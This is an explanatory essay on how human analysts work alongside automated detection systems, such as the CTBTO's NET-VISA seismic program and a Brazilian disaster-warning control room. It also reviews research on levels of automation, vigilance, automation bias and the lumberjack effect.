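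The heart study also weakens the argument that context gives people an advantage, at least in detection. The technicians knew things about the patients that the network didn't, but they still did worse. Context may still matter a great deal when a physician decides on treatment, which the study didn't test.

The argument that people cope better with unfamiliar situations comes out of these results fairly well. Analysts had picked the distant arrivals that the Californian version of PhaseNet missed. They had experience with such signals, so this isn't a test of people facing something entirely new, but the network had no way to draw on experience outside its training set. Retraining it also depended on the analysts' labels, and so did the original training. ("What human analysts add" looks at what such analysts still contribute when a machine makes the first pass.)

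The case for having people check the network depends on which recordings they see. A cardiologist who reviews only the recordings the network flags can remove false alarms, which is useful when nearly three quarters of the reports of ventricular tachycardia are false. To find what the network missed, someone would have to review recordings in which it found nothing. These error rates don't settle the argument from responsibility, which doesn't depend on accuracy.

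## What human analysts add

PhaseNet marks when a seismic wave arrived. The analysts whose picks trained it also decide which waves belong together, what caused them and whether a program's answer makes sense. Psychologists have studied this kind of work mainly among soldiers, nurses, firefighters and intelligence analysts. Two of their accounts help explain what people still do after a machine has processed the data.

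### How people fit an explanation to data

When people try to make sense of events, they begin with some viewpoint, however minimal. *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) calls this a frame. "That was a mine blast" and "this pump is cavitating" are both frames. Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* defines sense-making as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data.

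A person's frame affects what they treat as data. A seismologist who suspects a nearby earthquake will look for a slower wave within seconds of the first one, and may dismiss a faint signal ten minutes later as noise. A seismologist who suspects a large, distant earthquake may treat the same signal as important evidence.

*FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a report on the research behind the theory, describes six things people do with frames. They usually seek a frame that fits one or two striking facts, then elaborate it with more facts and inferences. When a fact doesn't fit, they may question the frame or preserve it by explaining the fact away. They may also compare the frame with rivals or switch to a new one, and switching can turn data they had discarded as noise into evidence.

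Preserving a frame is often sensible. Stations break, and a seismologist who abandoned an explanation whenever one station's data conflicted with it would rarely finish. But preserving a frame can also lead to large errors. Sieck and colleagues collected 14 stories from people who had got lost while driving, and describe how drivers who are wrong about where they are can misidentify one landmark after another to fit their mistaken belief. HASP's check for failed expectations was a crude defence against this kind of error.

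Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card's model, published in 2005, covers longer projects in which people also have to find the data. *Conversational Sensemaking*, by Preece, Webberley and Braines, describes the model's two loops. In the foraging loop, an analyst searches for information, puts anything that might be useful in a "shoebox" and picks out the best of it for an evidence file. In the sense-making loop, the analyst organises this evidence, forms hypotheses and builds a case for whoever has to decide. The analyst can go back from any step to an earlier one, for example when a new hypothesis requires information that nobody thought to collect.

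In a sensor network, machines do most of the work of finding and selecting relevant data. This saves analysts an enormous amount of reading, but it also keeps them from going back to the data unless they can see the original recordings as well as the machine's selection.

### How good the evidence is

Klein's research company developed the data/frame theory from interviews with army officers, its researchers' stories about driving, and records of earlier studies of fire commanders, neonatal nurses and navy combat teams. The researchers revised the theory to fit these cases, so the cases can't serve as an independent test of it.

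Sieck and colleagues ran experiments, mostly to find out how experts differ from novices. In one, 11 army specialists read reports from peacekeeping in Bosnia and explained what they thought was going on. The experts and the novices spent similar shares of their thinking on elaborating a frame (just over 60 percent), questioning it (about a third) and comparing it with others (5 percent or less). With only five experts, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference.

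A larger experiment used a true story from Kosovo. The US military had been escorting a bus that took Serb students to college. When it reduced the escort, the number of passengers fell from 60 to 80 a day to 10. Of the 17 participants with field experience in this kind of work, five asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with three of the other 43. Only three of the 60 thought of the right answer, that the students' mothers wouldn't let them go, and experience made no difference to whether they did. In real work a good question might have led to the answer, but the participants only had a written description and couldn't ask anyone.

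The results were also mixed on whether experts avoid settling on an explanation too early. In a story about an Afghan governor who might have been working against the United States, 77 percent of the experienced group questioned the evidence against him, compared with 45 percent of people with no military background. But the experienced group was also more confident from the start that it understood the situation.

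Pirolli and Card's loops rest on even less direct evidence. Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, reports interviews with ten intelligence analysts and calls the diagram of the loops "notional". He also describes tests of a method for reducing confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst makes a table comparing the evidence with several hypotheses and tries to disprove each one. In an experiment at MITRE, everyone showed the bias, but people who used the table distorted the evidence less. Pirolli's team then tested a version that groups could share. Groups whose members started with different views showed less bias than like-minded groups, but no less than people working alone.

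These tests support the idea that people hold on to their frames. They don't show whether analysis runs in two loops, so the two-loop account is perhaps better treated as a convenient description than as a finding.

A machine can also supply the frame that people use to interpret data. In *Mixed-Initiative Sensemaking with Automation*, Alotaibi and Baber (2022) asked four people to sort 22 cards of information about a fictional attack, and then to sort some of them again. The participants were much more consistent with headings they had made up than with headings the researchers gave them (average correlations of about 0.9 and 0.56). Four people are far too few for a firm conclusion, but analysts who monitor nuclear tests face a similar situation every day, because they start with a list of events that a program has put together.

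### The nuclear-test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has 187 signatories but isn't yet in force, and its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the monitoring system provisionally. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Some measure ground movement, underwater sound or infrasound (sound in the air too low for people to hear), and others collect radioactive particles and gases. The following concerns the first three kinds of station.

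For ground movement and underwater sound, a detection program compares the signal's average strength over a short period with its average over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio is high enough. A separate program for infrasound looks for signals that match closely across a station's pressure sensors. The software also measures features of each detection, such as its arrival time, direction and apparent speed across the station. Another program then groups the detections into events, as ESAL did in 1990.

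*Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes three automatic lists, which the data centre produces one, four and six hours after the recordings arrive. The one-hour list uses the main seismic stations and the underwater ones. When it contains an event, the centre requests recordings from auxiliary seismic stations. These recordings go into the four-hour list, along with infrasound. The centre makes further requests based on the events in that list, and the six-hour list includes the results.

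Analysts start from the six-hour list. They correct arrival times, add arrivals that the program missed and reject events that it wrongly formed from unrelated detections. Sometimes the program splits a large earthquake into several events, or combines waves from several earthquakes into one event, and the analyst has to regroup the waves correctly. Finally, analysts look for events missing from the list, which they call scanning.

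Analysts save every valid event, and those that enough stations recorded well go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, count 1,019,870 saved events from 2000 to 2024, or about 112 a day, of which 815,005 went into the bulletin. The centre sends its results to the member states, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

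### A program that learns from corrections

Since 2001, a program called Global Association has compiled the automatic lists. It divides the Earth's surface into cells and, for each location, tries the possible combinations of detections. This produces many overlapping events. The program uses many settings to decide which to keep, and engineers find these settings difficult and slow to adjust.

In 2009 the CTBTO held a workshop with machine-learning researchers, which led to a program called NET-VISA. It is Bayesian, meaning that it combines how likely something was beforehand with how well it explains the evidence. Given all the detections *D*, NET-VISA looks for the set of events *E* that makes the following product as large as possible:

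$$P(E)\,P(D \mid E)$$

The first part is the probability of those events before anyone looks at the detections. It comes from ten years of earthquake records, plus a small probability of an event anywhere on Earth. The second part is the probability that those events would produce these detections. The program must also account for the remaining detections as noise or coda, the trail of scattered waves that follows an arrival.

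A missing detection can also be evidence against an event. Suppose a station records 95 percent of events of a certain size and distance. If it records nothing, the odds that such an event happened fall about twentyfold, because the station would miss a real one only 5 percent of the time.

There are far too many possible sets of events to try them all. NET-VISA therefore begins with detections that could be P waves and proposes events that would explain them. It then alternates between two steps. In one, it reassigns arrivals to events. In the other, it tries 100 random changes to an event's position, depth, time and magnitude and keeps the best. It gives each event a score, which compares two explanations of the same arrivals:

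$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{the event happened and caused them})}{P(\text{no event happened and they are noise or coda})}$$

If the score is below one, the program drops the event.

NET-VISA learns many of its probabilities from the analysts. At each station, the difference *x* between the predicted and actual arrival time follows a curve whose peak *b* and width *μ* the program estimates from events that analysts have saved:

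$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2\mu}\,e^{-|x-b|/\mu}$$

If the saved events show that waves usually reach a station half a second later than the standard travel times predict, *b* moves to half a second. The program learns errors in direction and apparent speed in the same way. ESAL's developers had to turn corrections into new rules by hand, whereas analysts now improve NET-VISA by doing their normal work. But NET-VISA can't learn from a kind of event that the programs and the analysts all overlook, because the saved list contains no examples of it.

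When the centre put NET-VISA into service, it had the program relearn these errors every week from the latest 60 days of saved events. The developers chose 60 days by testing different periods, counting a missed event as ten times as costly as a false one. If the same costs governed which events to show analysts, an event with probability *p* of being real would be worth showing whenever

$$10p > 1-p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

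With those costs, a list on which most events are false could still be a good one.

The developers have since moved away from weekly relearning. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, describe a version that learns from five to ten years of data and then keeps the same probabilities for a year or longer. They expect this to make the results more consistent. However, the program will probably adapt more slowly when a station's behaviour changes.

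### How much work the programs leave

From July 2017 the centre ran NET-VISA alongside Global Association, and from June 2018 both used the same set of detections. The table compares their lists with the reviewed bulletin for July 2018 to July 2019.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewed events that the program found | 69.75% | 86.36% |
| Share of the program's events that were not in the reviewed bulletin | 55.90% | 52.54% |

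Global Association missed about 30 of every 100 reviewed events, while NET-VISA missed about 14. The share of events that failed to reach the bulletin was no higher for NET-VISA, so it did more than lower a threshold. More than half of each program's events still didn't reach the bulletin, which left analysts with plenty to do.

A program could get credit for finding an event if its version shared two arrivals with the analysts' version, began within two minutes of it and lay within 20 degrees (about 2,200 kilometres) of it. An event that counts as found may therefore still need a lot of correction. The events missing from the bulletin weren't all false, since about a fifth of the events that analysts have saved since 2000 were real but didn't meet the bulletin's requirements.

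A deeper problem is that analysts make the reviewed bulletin against which the programs are measured. They start from Global Association's list, so that program influences what they look at. Since 2018 they have also seen extra events from NET-VISA, which is trained on their earlier work. An event missed by the analysts and all the programs doesn't count against any of them. The table therefore shows how closely each program agreed with the analysts, and only indirectly how many real events it found.

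### What analysts find

Analysts add a substantial number of events. Rambolamanana and colleagues found that about 20 percent of the events analysts saved were missing from the six-hour list. In 2025, Ali and Alamneh reported that scanning added about 17 percent of the events in the final reviewed bulletin. Most of the added events were below magnitude 4 and had fewer than eight of the arrivals that analysts use to define an event.

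Small events matter to the treaty because a country that wanted to hide a test would presumably keep it small. But Global Association detected every nuclear test that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, including the first, at magnitude 4.1, so analysts weren't needed to find them. The events analysts add have mostly improved the record of earthquakes, although a good record of ordinary small events probably makes an unusual one easier to recognise.

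Analysts also rely on software for much of the scanning. According to Ali and Alamneh, they use one tool that shows when waves from a possible event should reach each station, and another that suggests events from NET-VISA. They also search the waveforms by eye, especially after large earthquakes, when aftershocks overlap. The 17 percent includes events found by all these methods, so it doesn't measure what people would find unaided.

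*Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, by Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, estimates how much the program helped by comparing a 1,200-day period after analysts began using its suggestions in January 2018 with two earlier periods of the same length. Analysts saved 4.6 percent more events, or about seven more a day, and the number of scanned events rose by 17.9 percent. More earthquakes can't explain the increase, because there were fewer over those years and the automatic list became slightly shorter as a result. The comparison can't entirely rule out other changes, such as in how analysts worked.

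### What analysts miss

Before NET-VISA went into regular use, two analysts tested it on three days of data that their colleagues had already reviewed and scanned. The program suggested 116 events that weren't on their colleagues' list. The two analysts accepted 42 of them, or 14 a day, as valid events that their colleagues had missed even though they could look at every recording. Six of the 42 were good enough for the reviewed bulletin.

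The same test shows why the centre still had people check the program's suggestions. The analysts rejected the other 74. In a second test, they removed all the scanned events from five days of data and looked at what NET-VISA suggested. They accepted 75 of its 177 events, and 33 qualified for the bulletin. The program was good at proposing events, but the analysts rejected more than half of its proposals in both tests.

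Analysts decided what counted as valid in these tests too. A comparison for 2013 avoided this by using events that the International Seismological Centre had confirmed independently and whose positions were known to within 5 kilometres. NET-VISA's list contained more of these events than the analysts' saved list, and both contained more than Global Association's. Twenty events appeared on the analysts' and NET-VISA's lists but not on Global Association's, and eight appeared only on the analysts'.

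This is the strongest evidence that the program can find real events better than people do, but it has limits. NET-VISA listed 62,487 events that year and the analysts saved 42,782, so NET-VISA had more chances to match a confirmed event, and the comparison didn't count false events. The analysts had also started from Global Association's list. They might have done better with a more accurate one, especially if, as the data/frame account holds, people's first explanation affects which data they notice.

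### Checking the program itself

Analysts can also notice that the output as a whole looks odd. In 2018 and 2019, NET-VISA reported more than twice as many events as Global Association in an area around the eastern Mediterranean (3,188 compared with 1,478), while the difference worldwide was only 16 percent. Analysts confirmed at least some of the extra events, but someone still had to explain the regional difference.

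One explanation was that Global Association had wrongly placed some of the events in the deep earthquake zone beneath the Aegean. Another was that NET-VISA made more use of auxiliary stations. The seismologists who investigated found that a single auxiliary station on Crete had contributed 5,050 arrivals to NET-VISA's events in the area and only 331 to Global Association's. They thought the second explanation was more likely but did not consider the matter settled. Nothing in either program would have triggered an investigation. Engineers could write a check for unusual regional counts, but probably only after a person had noticed the problem.

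People also worried that NET-VISA might miss a nuclear test in a quiet area, because it rates events as more likely where earthquakes have happened before. North Korea's 2013 test offered some reassurance. Its total score was 821.5, to which its location contributed only −12.7 on a logarithmic scale. Across all the events NET-VISA found in that year's data, the location's contribution ranged from −4.4 to −23.8. An unusual location therefore lowers the score only slightly when many stations have recorded a clear signal. A much smaller explosion, with weak signals at a few stations, would have less evidence to offset an unusual location.

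### NET-VISA's present status

In 2025, Working Group B, the member states' committee on verification, approved a plan to make NET-VISA's list the new starting point for analysts. The version it approved uses the long-term probabilities. CTBTO recorded the decision in the annual report it published in June 2026, but didn't say there that the switch had taken place.

Analysts will still review the events. The CTBTO is developing new software for them, and 25 national data centres gave feedback on a new analysis interface in a trial that ended in July 2025. The CTBTO planned another round of testing for 2026, which also covers a new method of locating events. NET-VISA's developers hope that a more complete list of events will leave analysts more time for work that needs their knowledge. However, the reviewed bulletin will become a weaker test of NET-VISA because analysts will have started from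 the program's own list, so independently confirmed events will matter more as a check.

### Local knowledge in a Brazilian control room

A seismic analyst's main advantage over the grouping programs is access to the waveforms, which a better program could in principle also use. Some useful information, however, isn't in any sensor reading. Horita, Baptista and Porto de Albuquerque (2020), in *Exploring the use of IoT Data for Heightened Situational Awareness*, studied this at Cemaden, Brazil's national centre for warnings of floods, landslides and droughts. They observed the control room and held 12 interviews with its staff, eight in 2016 and four in 2019.

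Cemaden replaced a patchwork of local teams with one control room. Its network grew from 258 rain gauges in 2012 to 4,375 in 2019, and by 2016 it was monitoring almost 1,000 municipalities. Five to seven people work each six-hour shift, including at least one meteorologist, one hydrologist, one geologist and one disaster analyst. The meteorologist points out areas where heavy rain is likely. The hydrologist and the geologist then look at current and past readings from those areas and decide whether to send a warning to the national response agency.

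The same amount of rain can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, depending on things a rain gauge doesn't measure, such as how steep the hillside is and how many houses are on it. One geologist described a limit of 120 millimetres in 24 hours on the coast and 80 millimetres in 72 hours for some municipalities, such as those around São Paulo. For crowded urban areas with a history of disasters, the staff used a much lower limit, for example 60 millimetres in 24 hours.

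The staff also had to fill gaps in the network. A hydrologist explained that a municipality might have several rivers and only one sensor, and that without data "we go on with our feelings". Experience helped them interpret the readings they did have. A meteorologist said that the system sometimes showed a large volume of rain, and the operator had to check other sources to work out whether it would fall within the next 24 hours.

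Horita and colleagues conclude that the sensors helped staff see and understand what was happening, but that staff still needed local knowledge and experience to anticipate a disaster. This is plausible, but the interviews only show how the staff believed they worked. The study didn't compare their warnings with the landslides and floods that followed, or with a program's output from the same data. The operators agreed that people should have the "final vote" on critical warnings, mainly because a warning can set off a mass evacuation, a reason that concerns responsibility as much as accuracy.

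The operators didn't always have the local knowledge they needed, either. One geologist said they didn't know most of the places they issued warnings for, so they had to rely on the volume and intensity of rainfall. Keeping a person in the control room doesn't preserve what the old local teams knew unless that person knows the place or can ask someone who does.

Some of this knowledge can also go into software. The different rainfall limits are simple rules once someone has worked them out, and Cemaden was already using a landslide system that applied common criteria. One geologist said the system helped operators with different backgrounds make more consistent decisions and partly made up for missing specialists. Another said colleagues were reluctant to give up their usual methods. Software is less help with facts that nobody has recorded, such as a newly blocked drain or houses built on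 a slope last month, so the control room needs someone in the area to report them.

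## What happens to people who supervise automated systems

Seismic analysts can correct a program's list of events because they know what an earthquake looks like on a trace and are looking closely. Supervising a machine can weaken both their knowledge and their attention. People who plan automation usually start instead by asking which jobs humans do better and which ones machines do better.

### Dividing the work by ability

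The best-known list of what people and machines each do better comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control that Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. Fitts's group rated people above the machines of the time at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, generalising from examples and using judgement. They rated machines higher at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once.

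The first two human advantages are now the least convincing. DeepRhythmAI missed far fewer dangerous heart rhythms than technicians did, and NET-VISA found earthquakes that analysts had overlooked. Designers also rarely have the data they need to use such lists. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that a designer would need measurements of how well people do each task under the conditions of the new system. They quote a 1985 review by Price, who thought nobody would ever have enough of these measurements.

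### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles at MIT, described ten ways a person and a computer can share a decision.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
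| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

At levels 1 to 5, a human is in the loop. At level 6, the human is on the loop, because the computer acts unless the human objects. From level 8 up, the human may not know there is an action to stop.

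Software in a control room may do nearly all of one step and none of the next, so a single level of automation doesn't describe the room well. The model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 therefore has a separate level for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Suppose a control room runs a chemical reactor and its cooling system. Software collects thousands of readings and hides the unimportant alarms, so the first stage is highly automated. Another program names the most likely fault but leaves the readings on the screen, so analysis is moderately automated. That program recommends one response (level 4), and the operator moves the valve by hand (level 1). If the company later lets the program move the valve unless the operator objects within 30 seconds, it raises the level of automation in the last two stages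 and leaves the first two unchanged. The reactor's emergency shutdown performs all four stages without human input.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each setting first by its effect on the operator's workload, skill, readiness to check the machine and situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and will probably do next). They wanted designers to then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

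Some of the intended users have found levels of automation hard to apply. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines based policies on a fixed scale of cockpit automation and then dropped them, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning describe trying to work out the level of automation in six nuclear control-room scenarios from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

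### The job that is left

Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a more basic objection in their 2002 paper *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). Fitts's list and the ladders of automation levels treat work as a fixed set of tasks that a designer can assign to people or machines. Dekker and Woods argue that automating a task changes the human job instead of shrinking it. It creates new tasks, because someone has to set the machine up, follow what it is doing, work out why it did something odd and judge when to overrule it.

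The heart study shows that replacing the technician with a network also changes the physician's job, because the physician must now reject many more false reports. A designer who compared only how well the network and the technician read heartbeats would overlook this.

Dekker and Woods don't offer a way to calculate how a job will change, so their objection is hard to use when designing a system. But experimenters have measured several ways in which supervising a machine differs from doing the work.

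### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British airmen who searched for submarines by radar seemed to miss more of them as a watch went on. Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job and published the work in 1948. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours. It moved one step a second, and they had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times in each half hour.

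The double jump was easy to see for anyone paying attention, but participants missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later half hour. Mackworth prevented this decline by giving people half an hour's rest between half-hour watches, or by telling them after each jump whether they had caught it.

One in 150 movements of Mackworth's clock was a double jump, which is very frequent by the standards of a sensor network. In the earlier example of 10,000 sensors, the alarm missed about one fault a day among 14.4 million readings. Nobody could find that fault by watching the readings the way Mackworth's participants watched the clock. The company also couldn't easily tell operators whether they had caught each signal, because it wouldn't know about the missed fault until something broke.

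### Losing track and losing skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that a company automates a process because it expects the machine to control it better than a person, but then asks a person to monitor the machine and take over if it fails. People are poor at monitoring for long periods, and those who rarely control the process by hand get worse at it. When they do have to take over, something is probably wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

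Bainbridge also noted that it takes time to understand a running process. Operators who controlled a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone called to a screen by an alarm doesn't have that time. She thought that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. NASA faced a similar loss of skills when its Apollo veterans approached retirement.

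Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the loss of awareness in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. People who had relied on full automation took longer to make their next decision than those who had worked by hand. They noticed the facts on the screen about as well but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm.

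Later work mostly supports a connection between awareness and performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate positive association between the two. This doesn't show which causes which, since an operator who is coping well has more time to look around. People may also not notice that they have lost track. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a driving-simulator study at Macquarie University in which people supervising an automated car overestimated their awareness and their readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving.

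Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' control of the aircraft was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the navigation display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same holds in other jobs, an analyst who stops reading raw waveforms may still pick an arrival accurately but be slower to see that the program has put together the wrong event.

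### Automation bias

A supervisor who is awake, skilled and well informed can still accept a wrong answer. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simplified flying task on a computer, which required them to keep a marker on target while watching a set of gauges and responding when a reading went out of range. Half also had an automated aid that watched the gauges, announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

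The aid sometimes failed to announce events that were plainly visible on the gauges. Students with the aid responded to 59 percent of these events, while students without it responded to 97 percent of the same events. At other times the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65 percent of the time. Students without the aid received no recommendations, so this second figure has no direct comparison and is less clear evidence of bias than the first.

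A little arithmetic shows how much this can take away. Suppose that an aid announces 94 percent of events, that the person always responds to those, and that the person catches 59 percent of the others. Together they catch

$$0.94 + 0.06 \times 0.59 \approx 0.975$$

or 97.5 percent, hardly more than the 97 percent that the students caught alone. The aid would save effort, but almost none of its accuracy would reach the final result. If the person had kept watching as carefully as before, the pair would have caught 99.8 percent.

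Professionals make the same errors in trusting a machine as students in a short experiment, who have little to lose. When Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator in 1998, every pilot who got a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. In a follow-up with students, Skitka and colleagues found that two people did no better than one, so a second supervisor isn't necessarily a safeguard.

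Most of this research involved simple aids that followed fixed rules. Macnamara (2026) suggests that people may be even more prone to accept the output of AI, because developers often design it to imitate an expert. In an experiment consistent with this suggestion, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the rating was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so experience gave some protection.

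An aid can cause such errors and still be worth having. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research on decision support in health care and other fields. They write that performance usually improved overall, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors the software could introduce. (The accuracy of people and AI working together is a subject of "Sending only the uncertain cases to a person".)

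### More automation, harder falls

If automation helps people while it works but leaves them less prepared for its failure, both effects should grow as designers automate more. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They considered the degree of automation higher if it applied to a later stage or reached a higher level within a stage.

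Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by results, treating conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which without ties is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where *n* is the number of conditions, *C* is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and *D* is the number that they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher value, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

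| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The gain in routine work was clear. The loss after a breakdown was weaker but statistically significant. The loss of awareness was barely significant, and the drop in workload narrowly missed significance. These are correlations between rankings, so they show how consistently automation helped or hurt, but not by how much.

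Onnasch and colleagues then looked at six experiments that had compared automated analysis with automated choice of action. The correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and the one with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They concluded that people recover much worse once the machine chooses the action, and recommended that operators keep some part in choosing if recovery by hand is a serious concern. That is a sensible precaution, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, a co-author of the meta-analysis, had worked on both.

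Even a strong lumberjack effect wouldn't always be a reason to automate less. Suppose that more automation gains *g* in each period when it works and adds a loss of *l* in each period when it fails. If it fails in a share *q* of periods, it pays whenever

$$(1-q)\,g > q\,l, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

If automation gains a company $1,000 a week but loses it an extra $200,000 per failure, it is worth having if it fails less than once in 201 weeks (about four years). But the company can't estimate well how often a failure it has never seen will occur, and the extra loss per failure grows as its operators lose practice.

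### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four, which used military staff, air traffic controllers or airline pilots, and found little sign of the lumberjack effect. Only one of the four measured how people performed after a breakdown, and in that experiment the degree of automation made no difference.

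*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews ran a full simulation of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed operating procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computer, and in each scenario a valve failed to close. More automation made no measurable difference to the crews' workload or to how they handled the failure. It increased their situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

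Other simulator work at Halden, the Norwegian research centre where Skraaning worked, gave similar results. In 2009 an automatic system took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators new to such a system helped it through failures. Researchers picked out 144 moments when the crews might have lost track of the plant, and experts thought they probably had in 17. After the experts examined those 17 closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In a smaller French experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not affect awareness or the handling of failures. However, most of the participants were engineers who worked alone, and they could ignore the automated procedures.

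Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when an aid itself stops or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, the valve failed but the computer that helped with the procedures kept working, and one would expect a working aid to help with a stuck valve.

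They also question the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance during the failure. Operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop when the automation did more, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion that evidence for the effect in complex work is lacking.

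The difference in what failed probably explains much of the disagreement. The nuclear result is still relevant, since plant operators deal with faulty valves and sensors far more often than with broken decision aids, and the experiment suggests that an aid need not make them worse at handling those faults. But the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a seismic network stops recognising earthquakes or a heart monitor stops checking for abnormal rhythms.

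Training probably also matters. Licensed operators rehearse failures in simulators and know the plant independently of the aid, whereas a student in a laboratory may know the process only from an hour's practice with the automation. Roth and colleagues saw a similar difference among repair technicians, who recovered from the expert system's mistakes when they understood the equipment. The kind of work could be another reason. Going through a procedure step by step keeps a person involved even if a computer tracks the steps, while many laboratory tasks leave people with nothing to do but watch. Nobody has separated these explanations by giving licensed crews and students the same aid and then making it fail.

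### Predicting who will handle the alarms

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent simulation with less experienced people. The participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The analysis covers 87 of the 92 who took part. They were divided into four groups. The first had an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. The second had an alarm system that filtered out non-critical alarms, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

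Everyone dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic control of a tank's pressure failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply, and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a cooling fault set off an alarm flood, and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague outside was supposed to have fixed the fault.

People reacted and recovered faster on the first two faults with the AI system, but it gave no clear benefit during the alarm flood. Filtering the alarms seemed to help during the flood, as significantly fewer people failed in the second group than in the first (p = 0.034). However, the researchers made 31 comparisons between these two groups, so they could expect one or two to look significant by chance.

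Amazu and colleagues then tried to predict from the plant's logs whether a person would succeed. They used the number of alarms, how quickly the person responded, how many alarms they acknowledged, how many plant diagrams they opened, the fault and the type of support. Their better model, a Bayesian network, was right 89.5 percent of the time and identified 78 percent of the failures. Always predicting success would have been right about 72 percent of the time on the same test cases. The number of alarms and the type of fault were the most useful predictors, while the time a person took to make the first move did not help.

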